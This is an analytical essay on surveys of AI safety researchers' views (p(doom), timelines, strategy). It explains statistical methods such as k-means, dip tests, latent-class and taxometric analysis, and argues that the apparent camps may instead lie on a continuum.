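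P(doom) might be a poor guide to strategy among people who work on AI safety. A 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify drastic measures, so someone at 10% may support a pause as firmly as someone at 60%. Nobody at the summit put the risk below 5%, and differences in p(doom) might predict support for a pause much better in a sample that also included people who think the danger is negligible.

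Answers to strategy questions also depend on how the questions are worded. The summit survey asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each area than it does now. One respondent said they considered all the areas extremely important, so they answered mainly based on which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it. We can't infer from either answer how dangerous the respondent thinks AI is.

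### Timelines and strategy

On strategy, respondents at the summit divided most clearly over misaligned AI takeover, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control. They rated whether each area should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned takeover averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer. Respondents who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

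Two other areas scored higher. Work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps keep it permanently, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted this work to get more resources. Work on better futures, which is about how good the future will be if humanity survives, averaged +0.51.

An average of −0.14 across 59 people is a total of about −8, so if eight people had each answered one step higher, the average would have been about zero. The difference between people with shorter and longer timelines is more interesting than the overall average, but the organisers report no correlation or margin of error for it in the text. It also doesn't show that there are two groups, since a gradual decline in support from the earliest dates to the latest would make the two averages differ too.

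The division fits the familiar argument that if AGI comes soon, researchers have little time to stop it going wrong. But people with longer timelines don't necessarily think misaligned AI is harmless. They may believe that it already gets its fair share of the field's attention, or that other dangers will have time to become serious first.

Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. The write-up doesn't break these choices down by timeline, so we can't tell whether the preference for institutional work was general or came mainly from people with the shortest or longest timelines.

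The commenter who complained that the guest list favoured one cluster also objected that the organisers had asked guests to read memos by prominent members of that cluster, then presented the guests' answers as the opinions of the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for giving more priority to AI-enabled human takeover, which then got the highest rating of any area in the survey.

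An organiser agreed that the group was selected, as one would expect at an event on existential risk, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover. Some people had read those memos before answering. But the organiser thought the effect was smaller than the commenter implied. The organisers had recommended certain memos at first but soon ordered them by attendees' votes, and memos on the risks from aligned AI were popular. Many attendees had probably considered these questions long before, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked complete data on this.

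The commenter who listed five other clusters felt this reply missed the point. An attendee thought two or three of those five were decently represented.

The memos are a good reason to distrust the +0.78, but they explain the division over misaligned takeover less convincingly, unless people with longer timelines read more of them or were easier to persuade. The guest list is a bigger problem for the correlations. If the people missing were mostly pause campaigners with short timelines and academics with long ones, inviting them would probably have strengthened the links between timelines, risk and strategy. The organiser concluded from the survey that leaders in the field have a wide range of views.

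The commenter who criticised the guest list also found the questions about resources confusing. Some respondents may have assumed that total resources could grow and asked for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, where more for one area means less for another. These respondents could give misaligned takeover a −1 while still considering it the greatest danger.

### Employers and kinds of research

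Bensinger's survey is from May 2021, eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT. It shows how pessimism varied with people's employers and the kind of research they did, but it didn't ask about timelines or strategy. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Open Philanthropy passed the survey on to their colleagues.

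One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. The other asked about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* gives the individual answers of 27 people, 19 who left comments and eight others listed in a footnote. The correlation between their answers to the two questions is 0.77. They aren't a representative sample, since the more pessimistic respondents were more likely to comment. The figure is still a useful comparison for the summit's −0.25, because it suggests how closely two answers go together when both are about much the same fear. There were exceptions, such as one person who answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second because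 they thought technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

Bensinger later broke down the answers to the second question by employer:

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people) | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named (17 people) | 45% | 35% |

The five MIRI respondents look like a distinct group. If their mean was exactly 80% and their median exactly 70%, all five must have answered at least 60%, because no answer can exceed 100%. At least half of the 22 people from other named employers answered 26% or less. But MIRI's staff may not have been the only very pessimistic respondents. Six of the people Bensinger quotes answered 70% or more, and only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, so at least one of the six did not. That person could have worked at MIRI without saying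 so, or could have come from somewhere else.

The other employers were harder to tell apart from their staff's answers. A technical researcher at CHAI and a member of the Future of Humanity Institute's general staff gave identical answers to both questions (10% and 15%). A technical researcher at OpenAI gave the same answers as one who named no employer (25% and 30%).

Two surveys of the same field can disagree because their respondents work for different employers. The survey by Clarke and colleagues asked for the overall probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and one of the people who ran it later reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Of the 43 respondents who named an employer, only one worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey.

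MIRI can't explain the whole difference between the surveys. Without MIRI and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's median was still 26%, even though Clarke's question was broader and included deliberate misuse of AI. The two surveys also went to different organisations. Bensinger asked people to write down a number, while Clarke and colleagues provided a list that began at 0.0001%, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger thought such a list might make low answers seem normal.

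There is even less evidence comparing technical and strategy researchers. Bensinger counted 15 respondents who did technical research and four who did strategy research at MIRI, OpenAI, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Ten of the technical researchers and one of the strategy researchers gave an answer above 10% to the question about too little safety research. Even if the two groups held the same opinions, there would be about an 18% chance of finding at most one of the four strategy researchers above 10%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at such organisations would be above 10%, but 11 of the 19 (58%) were. He had overestimated how pessimistic his colleagues were, as AE Studio's respondents did three years later.

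### A request to measure the whole package

After the 2022 LessWrong census, a user wrote that divisions such as Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform combine many separate beliefs, and that this is reasonable if the beliefs are correlated. The user suggested that the census ask about each belief separately, so that factor analysis could show which ones go together.

The 2023 census included 20 statements that a user called Tailcalled had developed elsewhere, and respondents rated each from 1 to 5. The subjects ranged from corporate wages and fashion to genetically modified crops and whether the moon landing was faked. A few statements mentioned AI, including one that computers lack the creativity to replace designers, but none covered Aaronson's eight points. Tailcalled combined the average answers with a five-factor model, based on a sample from the online survey platform Prolific, to predict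 which beliefs go with LessWrong membership. This could help distinguish LessWrong users from other people, but it couldn't reveal camps among those who work on AI safety.

The 2024 census asked about people's use of language models instead of their beliefs about alignment. For the next edition, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, the organiser mentioned adding questions at the LessWrong team's request, so there is an established way to add new ones. Correlating each pair of Aaronson's eight points would produce 28 correlations. With 558 respondents, as in 2023, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.08. With only the 62 people who counted themselves as members of the AI alignment community in 2024, it would be about ±0.25, too large to distinguish most weak correlations from zero.

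## How statistics can tell groups from a continuum

A census that asked every AI safety researcher about all eight of Aaronson's points would produce precise correlations, but they still wouldn't show whether the researchers form camps. Suppose half of the researchers belong to one group and half to another. Within each group, answers to any question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and answers to different questions are unrelated. The groups differ only in that their averages are a distance d apart on every question. The correlation between any two questions is then

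r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

One group's average is d/2 above the overall average on both questions, and the other's is d/2 below. This adds d²/4 to the variance of each question and to their covariance, which is the average product of people's distances from the two overall averages. Differences within the groups add 1 to each variance and nothing to the covariance.

At the summit, expecting AGI sooner correlated at 0.25 with giving a high risk estimate. Two groups whose averages were 1.15 standard deviations apart on both questions would produce the same correlation, but they would be very hard to see. A plot of either question would have a single peak, because two equal bell curves make two peaks only if their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. If we guessed people's group from which side of the midpoint they were on, we would be wrong about 28% of them.

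A continuum can produce this correlation too. Suppose every answer depends partly on one continuous scale of pessimism, and each question correlates with that scale at 0.5. Statisticians call this figure the question's loading. If the questions have nothing else in common, any two of them correlate at 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

| Correlation | Distance between two equal groups | People misplaced by a midpoint cut | Peaks in the plot | Loading on a single scale |
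|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 37% | One | 0.32 |
| 0.25 (AGI dates and risk at the summit) | 1.15 | 28% | One | 0.50 |
| 0.48 (average among the public's 16 worries) | 1.92 | 17% | One | 0.69 |
| 0.77 (Bensinger's two questions) | 3.66 | 3% | Two | 0.88 |

Measuring more correlations doesn't help tell groups from a continuum. If a share p of the population belongs to one of two groups, and the groups are d₁ apart on one question and d₂ apart on another, the covariance between the two questions is p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂. If people instead vary along a single scale, the correlation between two questions is the product of their loadings. Both formulas multiply a number for one question by a number for the other, so for any two-group model there is a one-scale model with the same correlations, and vice versa. Likewise, two scales can reproduce the correlations from three groups, and three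 scales can reproduce those from four.

Analysts can easily find whichever structure they look for. In simulations, Lubke and Neale found that analysts who consider only continuous factors may extract too many factors when the population consists of groups, and that those who consider only latent classes may extract too many classes when the answers depend on continuous factors. Field's network of beliefs among 111 AI experts is built only on correlations.

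A correlation may arise without a hidden group or scale. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* uses the example of fear and loathing, which might go together because one leads to the other or because both reflect some hidden characteristic. Similarly, expecting short timelines might itself make people more pessimistic, as Kokotajlo argued it should.

### Why k-means always finds groups

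Many programs for sorting people into groups use a method called k-means. The analyst first chooses the number of groups, k, and the program then works as follows:

1. Pick k starting points, called centres.
2. Assign each person to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nobody changes group.

The invented respondents under "One line" form a perfect continuum, with p(doom) answers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. If the two centres start at 10% and 20%, only the first person is nearer to the lower one. The centres then move to the averages of the two groups, 10% and 44%, so the person at 20% joins the lower group. The averages become 15% and 48%, and the person at 30% joins too. After that nobody moves, and the program's output is a group of three optimists averaging 20% and a group of five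 pessimists averaging 52%.

If the centres start at 60% and 70% instead, the result is five optimists averaging 28% and three pessimists averaging 60%. The two people at 40% have switched groups, though their answers are the same. Under "Two groups", both starts lead to the same division, so running k-means from several starting points is worthwhile. But a stable result doesn't prove there is a gap. In a large sample from a bell curve, k-means with two groups will cut near the mean almost every time.

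The two halves of a bell curve can look very different. Their averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split accounts for 64% of the variance. Because each half is narrower than the whole curve, the gap between the averages is also about 2.6 times the standard deviation within each half. *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* (Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) puts the height difference between young men and women at nearly 2 standard deviations. An analyst could therefore truthfully report that the two "clusters" differ more than men and women do in height, even though the cut falls where the distribution is most crowded.

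Polis, an online tool for showing where a large group of people agree and disagree, uses k-means on real opinions. Participants vote on short statements, and Polis groups those who vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes k-means as old, simple and very limited in the patterns it can find, though fairly predictable and easy to interpret. Polis chooses the number of groups by the silhouette coefficient. For each person, this is

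s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of the person's own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The average of s is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart. But b doesn't exist unless there is another group, so the coefficient can't be used to conclude that everybody belongs to one.

The size of the coefficient is still informative. It averages 0.49 for the division into three optimists and five pessimists under "One line", and 0.87 for the p(doom) answers under "Two groups". A program that only picks the best-scoring number of groups ignores this difference.

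Effective altruists once used Polis for a poll about the phrase "EA aligned", which members of the movement use for people who share its outlook. Polis divided the voters into four groups:

- people who called themselves effective altruists, cared about existential risk and didn't worry about fitting in
- people who disliked the phrase and didn't work in the movement's usual fields
- people who disliked the phrase, did work in those fields and had heard others dismissed as "not aligned"
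- people who worried about fitting in and found the movement a bit cultish, though they often took part in its social life.

Anyone in the movement may well recognise these types, but Polis would have divided almost any set of votes into at least two groups, each with some statements that its members supported more than other people did. One person also complained that Polis counted a statement they strongly endorsed the same as one they only slightly preferred to agree with. This removes information about whether opinions cluster at the extremes or in the middle.

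Some methods for choosing the number of groups can find just one. The gap statistic compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be if the same procedure divided data with no groups in it. *A data-driven approach to estimating the number of clusters in hierarchical clustering* tested it against three other rules on simulated data. When the data had a single cluster, the gap statistic found one in 91% of 200 runs. The other three rules never did, and one of them found 4.5 clusters on average. Any claim to have discovered camps, including the five worldviews reported among 740 Twitter accounts, is hard to assess without knowing whether the method could have found a single group.

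### Looking for two peaks

The dip test checks whether answers have more than one peak. It starts with a curve showing the share of respondents at or below each possible answer, then finds the one-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. Analysts usually calculate how often a sample of the same size from a flat distribution, which only just counts as one-peaked, would have a dip at least that large. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, they conclude that there are at least two peaks.

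On a single question, the test will miss any two equal groups less than 2 standard deviations apart. Averaging each person's answers to several questions can reveal them. If the groups are d standard deviations apart on each of k questions, averaging leaves the gap between them unchanged but shrinks the scatter within each group by a factor of √k, so the groups are then d × √k standard deviations apart.

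If the groups are 1.15 standard deviations apart on each question, averaging four questions separates them by 2.3, which produces a barely visible dip between their peaks. Averaging nine questions, the length of Heninger's list, separates them by 3.5, and less than half as many people would be at the midpoint as at either peak. If the answers instead depended on one bell-shaped scale of pessimism, the correlations would be the same, but the average would have a single peak however many questions we added.

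The same reasoning applies to the 403 members of the public who rated 16 worries about AI. If the average correlation of 0.48 between ratings came from two equal groups, with unrelated answers within each group, the groups' overall levels of concern would be 7.7 standard deviations apart. Hardly anyone would fall in between, so a plot of total scores could confirm or reject this explanation.

Real groups would rarely separate so cleanly. Members of the same camp may also differ in their general pessimism, which makes their answers correlate and fills in the dip. A small camp may appear only as a bump in the tail. The test also has little power in small samples, so failing to find a dip among 59 people is weak evidence of a continuum. Even a clear dip shows only that few people hold the views in the middle of that scale, and we would still have to check whether the people on each side also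 differ on other subjects.

### Comparing models of groups and scales

Analysts can also work out what overall pattern of answers each explanation predicts and see which fits the data best. A latent-class model has a few unobserved groups, each with its own size and its own probability of giving each answer. It assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group. A factor model uses continuous scales instead of groups. A factor mixture model uses both, so people can also vary by degree within a group.

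For each model, a program finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Models with more adjustable values nearly always fit better, so analysts add a penalty for complexity. The usual measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here m is the number of adjustable values, n is the number of respondents, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the model. A lower BIC is better. The evidence favours groups if a model with two or more classes has a clearly lower BIC than every model with only continuous scales.

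*The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* uses a mixed model that places people in a space with three continuous dimensions and treats the regions where they concentrate as classes. The paper excludes solutions in which any class had less than 5% of the sample, a cutoff that would have been three people at the summit.

In Lubke and Neale's simulations, comparing different mixed models usually revealed the true structure, though how well this worked depended on the distance between the classes and the number of people in each. The results also depend on which questions a survey asks. Lubke and Miller (2014) argue in *Does nature have joints worth carving?* that whether a trait appears to come in categories or degrees depends partly on how common each symptom is in the sample and on whether the sample comes from a clinic or the general population. A survey that asked only about extreme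 positions, such as whether doom is certain, might separate a few people from everyone else and show nothing about how the rest differ.

Analysts most easily get the comparison wrong when they fit only models with groups. Toffalini and colleagues simulated 200 people from a single population who answered eight questions, with the answers to every pair of questions correlated at 0.30. In all 1,000 runs, a standard clustering program that used BIC found between two and four groups.

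The penalty for complexity is probably part of the reason. A model of one population with eight correlated questions needs eight averages, eight variances and 28 correlations, or 44 values. A model of two groups with shared variances and no correlations inside them needs only 25. With 200 respondents, each value adds 5.3 to the BIC, so the false two-group model starts with an advantage of about 100. In a larger sample, the evidence for the correlations grows much faster than the penalty.

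The false groups generally differed only in level, with one low on nearly everything, another high on nearly everything, and sometimes a third in the middle. If safety researchers' answers depend on a general factor of doom, the same analysis could easily divide them into optimists, moderates and doomers. Toffalini and colleagues also reviewed 191 studies from 2016–2020 that clustered cognitive or behavioural data. The median study had 322 participants and reported three groups, and none of the studies concluded that there was only one group.

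Groups are harder to explain as sections of a single continuum when their profiles cross, meaning that each group scores higher than the other on some questions. In *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, a latent-class analysis found people who were relatively sceptical of everyday superstitions but less sceptical of other paranormal claims. A comparable finding in AI safety would be one group with short timelines and a low p(doom) and another with long timelines and a high p(doom), even though shorter timelines generally go with a higher p(doom). A single scale of pessimism couldn't produce such profiles, but two separate scales could, so an analyst should test that possibility before reporting a new camp.

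Skewed answers can also create spurious classes. Many programs model the answers within each class as a bell curve, which can't reproduce a distribution with one long tail. The program can improve the fit by adding a second, smaller class to cover the tail. This is a serious problem for p(doom), since machine-learning researchers' answers on extinction in 2023 had such a tail. From those answers, such a program would very likely report a large class with a low p(doom) and a small class with a high one, even if the number of people tapered off smoothly between them.

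Whether real groups exist may depend on how people join a camp. Toffalini and colleagues give the example of American party politics. If party allegiance shapes people's opinions on vaccines and other measures against COVID-19, an outsider could detect two clusters from the opinions alone. If people form their opinions first and then choose a party, the opinions may still lie on a continuum. By the same reasoning, clusters in AI safety are more likely if working at MIRI or Anthropic changes what people believe than if people apply to the organisation that best suits the beliefs they already hold.

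### Taxometric tests

Psychiatrists have long faced a similar question about whether conditions such as autism are distinct categories or the far end of a range. The psychologist Paul Meehl pioneered taxometric methods, which test for a boundary by examining how answers correlate.

One of these methods is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". It lines people up by their answers to one question and cuts the line at successive points. At each cut, it subtracts the average answer to another question below the cut from the average above it. For the eight invented respondents, lined up by p(doom), the differences in support for a pause are:

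| Position of the cut | "Two groups" | "One line" |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 people | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| After 4 people | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| After 6 people | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Plotted as a curve, the differences for the "Two groups" population form a hill that peaks at the boundary between the groups, while those for the "One line" population form a shallow dish that is lowest in the middle.

MAXCOV ("maximum covariance") also lines people up by one question, but then divides them into slices and calculates the covariance between two other questions within each slice. If there are two groups d apart, and a share p of the slice belongs to one of them, the covariance is p(1 − p) × d². For groups 2 standard deviations apart, it is 1 in a slice where they are evenly mixed and 0.19 in a slice where 95% of people belong to the same group. On a continuum, the covariance is about the same in every slice. Two related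 methods are MAXEIG, which extends the idea to more questions, and L-Mode, which estimates people's positions on one underlying scale and checks whether their distribution has two peaks.

Curves from real surveys are ragged, so analysts compare them with simulated ones. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, researchers generated two artificial populations of 100,000 people, one with categories and one with a continuum. Both had the same skew and correlations as the real answers. The researchers then drew 100 samples, each as large as the real one, to see what the curves would look like under each explanation. A common way to summarise such a comparison is the comparison curve fit index (CCFI):

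CCFI = distance from the continuum curve / (distance from the continuum curve + distance from the categories curve)

An index near 1 favours categories, an index near 0 favours a continuum, and anything around 0.5 is inconclusive.

Taxometric tests can easily be inconclusive, even with a large sample. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which 2,000 people from a perfect continuum answered three questions. Over 1,000 runs, the median CCFI was 0.47, and 95% of the values fell between 0.40 and 0.58. This was probably because the questions measured nearly the same thing, so the answers were also correlated among people on the same side of any supposed boundary. Extreme skew can mislead these tests too, although reproducing the skew in the simulated comparison data should help.

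*Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* recommends using both taxometric tests and model comparisons because they work differently. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only if the sample is sound.

### Trying again with other people

If the groups found in a survey are real, they should reappear in a survey of different people from the same population, but often they don't. *Using the Multidimensional AIMES to Estimate Connection-to-Nature in an Australian Population* reports a latent-class analysis of how connected Australians feel to nature. Two classes fitted best in one subsample and three in the other.

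A false division can also replicate very well. If k-means splits a bell curve into optimists and pessimists in one sample, it will probably do the same in the next, with similar averages for each group. Replication is good evidence that a division is not an accident of sampling, but it supports a gap between groups only if the method could have found a continuum in both samples.

A replication sample also has to be large enough. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, found clusters that differed in severity, which suggested a continuum. The researchers then ran a taxometric test on their main sample, but their replication sample was too small to repeat it.

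Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues cite two guidelines on sample size. Tein and colleagues concluded that finding latent classes takes at least 500 people and at least ten uncorrelated questions, with the classes differing by at least 0.8 standard deviations on each question. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that 20–30 people per group may be enough, but only if the groups are 3–4 standard deviations apart on all the questions combined. Groups that differ by 1.15 standard deviations on each question would be that far apart with 7–12 questions.

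Two equal camps at the summit would have had about 30 members each, enough under the second guideline that a survey with the right questions could have detected them. But a camp that made up 10% of the field would have contributed only six people to that survey and about 12 to AE Studio's. A survey would need 200–300 respondents to include 20–30 members of such a camp.

These guidelines cover how to detect real groups, not how to avoid finding false ones. A larger sample won't prevent false groups if the method always divides people up. Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues found that none of the clustering methods they tested could adequately distinguish one population from two under conditions they thought plausible for cognitive research.

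### Rounding and scales

Rounding alone can create a second peak in answers about p(doom). Suppose that, before rounding, 18 of 100 people would give a percentage in the 20s, 13 in the 30s, nine in the 40s, six in the 50s and four in the 60s. These counts fall steadily, but if everyone in the 40s and 50s answers "50%", they become 18, 13, 0, 15 and 4, which looks like a separate camp at 50%. A dip test will give the same false result, because it assumes that answers can take any value. To guard against this, an analyst can simulate answers with a single peak, round them in the same way and check whether their dips are as large as the one in the real data.

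The choice between percentages and log-odds matters even more. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and about −6.9 at 0.1%. If people's log-odds follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, a graph of them has one peak, at 0 (a probability of 50%). A graph of the same answers as percentages has two peaks, at about 2% and 98%, because the percentage scale squeezes everyone who is nearly certain into a few percentage points at either end. The two-peaked graph that surprised Heninger might have looked quite different on a log-odds scale.

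A project by the Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the problem with real forecasts. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After eight weeks of discussion, they gave these final probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

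| Group | Median | Range in percentages | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% | −13.8 to −3.9 |
| Concerned | 20% | 2.4% to 55% | −3.7 to 0.2 |

On the percentage scale, the sceptics are close together and the concerned participants are spread over more than 50 points, so k-means would tend to split the concerned group. On the log-odds scale, the sceptics' range is two and a half times as wide as the concerned group's, so k-means would tend to split the sceptics instead.

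Percentages are more natural for calculating expected deaths, while log-odds better reflect how much evidence it would take to move a person from one view to another. A claim that there are two camps is much more convincing if it holds on both scales. Log-odds are undefined for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, and the value an analyst substitutes can create an outlying group. Replacing 0% with 0.1% puts a person at −6.9, while 0.0001% puts the same person at −13.8.

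### Recruiting from the extremes

If these 22 forecasts, pooled together, formed two groups, that would only reflect how the institute recruited people. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. They looked for concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. This suited their aim of finding out why people disagree, but it left out most people with views in between.

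The two groups started with medians of 0.1% and 25%, and the discussion did little to bring them together. Because the participants were chosen for disagreeing, their continued disagreement doesn't show how many other people hold intermediate views. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting world events, so this isn't a split within AI safety either. Even with this selection, the groups' ranges nearly met by the end, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

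Recruitment had separated the groups on one question, but they were much closer on some related ones. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. They still differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

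Statistical tests can't correct for this kind of recruitment. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues simulated it by taking 1,000 people from a perfect continuum and adding 1,000 more from its top 1%. The median CCFI rose from 0.47 to 0.88, and none of the 1,000 runs gave a value below 0.80. Mixture modeling also strongly favored two groups, although it had correctly favored one when everyone came from the general population.

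The same thing seems to happen in published research. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues reviewed 85 taxometric analyses of autism, ADHD and language disorders. They reported that 20 of the 31 analyses that clearly or probably mixed people recruited in different ways found categories, compared with only 8 of the 54 that probably didn't. Some of this difference may reflect the conditions studied, since every study that tested autism itself as a category had some mixing. One of them, *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, used both taxometric tests and latent-class models. Toffalini and colleagues interpreted both sets of results as supporting categories, but both came from the same sample, and only some of its recruitment had targeted people with a diagnosis.

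If too few very pessimistic people replied to an AI safety survey, the organisers might send extra invitations to MIRI and to groups that campaign for a pause. The extra replies would help describe those people's views, but could also make one end of a continuum look like a separate group. Bensinger's recruitment by organisation carries a milder version of this risk, because it leaves out independent researchers whose views might fall between those of one employer's staff and another's. Organisers can avoid the problem by recording how each person was recruited and testing for groups only among those who responded to the same open invitation.

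## What the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts shows about two worldviews

Severin Field's survey is the best-known published source for the claim that expert opinion on AI risk falls into two clusters. He emailed 1,090 people, and the survey had 111 respondents, most of them academics. Respondents needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. Field could only estimate the response rate, at about 10%, because not everyone heard about the survey by email.

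Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5. Field took the statements from common objections to AI safety that he had found in earlier interviews. Respondents also said how well they knew terms from AI safety and machine learning. Each person then read a short text, randomly assigned from four that included a control, and rated statements again.

Field concluded that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", and he assigned these beliefs to them:

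- **AI as a controllable tool:** Future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated. We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent:** Sufficiently advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field's best evidence is that answers about control, risk and desired timelines were correlated. One of the strongest correlations in the survey was between how seriously people took AI risk and when they thought we should build AGI. Those who wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible had very different technical beliefs from those who never wanted AGI at all. Opinions also barely changed after the reading, which he took as a sign of robust and distinct worldviews.

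### A network of statements

To find the clusters, Field drew a network in which a line joins two statements if their answers have a correlation of at least 0.25 and a p-value below 0.05. With 111 respondents, a correlation of 0.25 has a p-value of about 0.008. If the answers were unrelated, chance would therefore produce only about 0.3 lines among the 36 possible pairs of the nine statements (36 × 0.008), so most of the lines probably reflect real connections between beliefs.

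The gaps in the network are less reliable. For a correlation of 0.25 among 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.42. In another sample of the same size, some of the weaker lines could easily disappear and new ones appear, so two clusters of statements might look more separate in one sample than in another.

The two clusters are groups of correlated beliefs, not groups of people. Field doesn't report sorting respondents into groups or testing the clusters against a single continuum, and the correlations alone are consistent with either discrete factions or a continuum.

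The two clusters may even be opposite ends of one scale, since the three "tool" statements are reasons not to worry and the two "agent" statements are reasons to worry. If Field had asked whether catastrophic risks are *understated*, that statement would have fallen in the "agent" cluster without anyone's opinion changing.

The link with desired timelines has the same limitation. People who want AGI as fast as possible and people who never want it gave the most extreme answers available, so we would expect them to disagree about risk whether few or many respondents fell between them.

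*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) takes the missing step with a survey of the general public. It uses answers to nine questions about AI risk to fit a latent-class model, then calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each class:

P(class | answers) = size of class × probability of these answers in that class / the same product added up over all classes

Suppose a model of Field's data had found two classes of equal size. In the "tool" class, 60% agree that we can always turn AI off and 60% agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. In the "agent" class, the figures are 10% and 95%. To classify somebody who agrees with both statements, we multiply each class's share of respondents by its two agreement rates, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "tool" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for "agent". This person therefore has a 79% chance of belonging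 to the "tool" class. If many respondents had probabilities like this, or closer to 50%, the two worldviews would describe them poorly. Probabilities close to 0% or 100% would fit Field's claim better, but he would still have to compare the model with a continuous one.

### Beliefs that don't stay in their clusters

Field's percentages show that many respondents must have mixed the two worldviews. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least 27% must have accepted the first "agent" belief but not the second. If respondents were split into two equal camps, at least 56% of the "tool" camp would have to agree with the first statement.

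Someone can be very worried about AI and still regard it as a tool, since AI could cause a catastrophe without having any goals of its own. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harm to society. The respondent's examples of such harm were fake news, growing inequality, and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more likely.

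Another statement was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning that their welfare matters for its own sake. Answers to this statement were almost unrelated to answers to the others, although people who see AI as an agent might be expected to agree and people who see it as a tool to disagree. The 57% who agreed were spread fairly evenly across academics, industry staff and safety researchers. Field's two views may well describe how experts think about control and danger, but they don't seem to extend to all their beliefs about AI.

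### About seven safety researchers

Field also gives average ratings by occupation. Three of the nine statements show how uneven the differences are:

| Statement | Field's category | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. | Tool | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always just turn AIs off. | Tool | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
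| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge. | Agent | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |

Safety researchers rejected two of the "tool" beliefs much more firmly than academics did. But the groups barely differed on a defining belief of the "agent" view, that AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. If experts simply divided into those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent, the groups would have differed greatly on this belief too.

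Judging by the averages, all these figures for safety researchers probably come from about seven people. When seven people give whole-number ratings, their average is always a whole number divided by seven, and 1.57, 1.29 and 3.71 are 11/7, 9/7 and 26/7 rounded to two decimal places. The safety researchers' averages on the other six statements also match sevenths. In a large group, an average given to two decimal places would match a seventh only about 7% of the time, so nine matches would be extremely unlikely.

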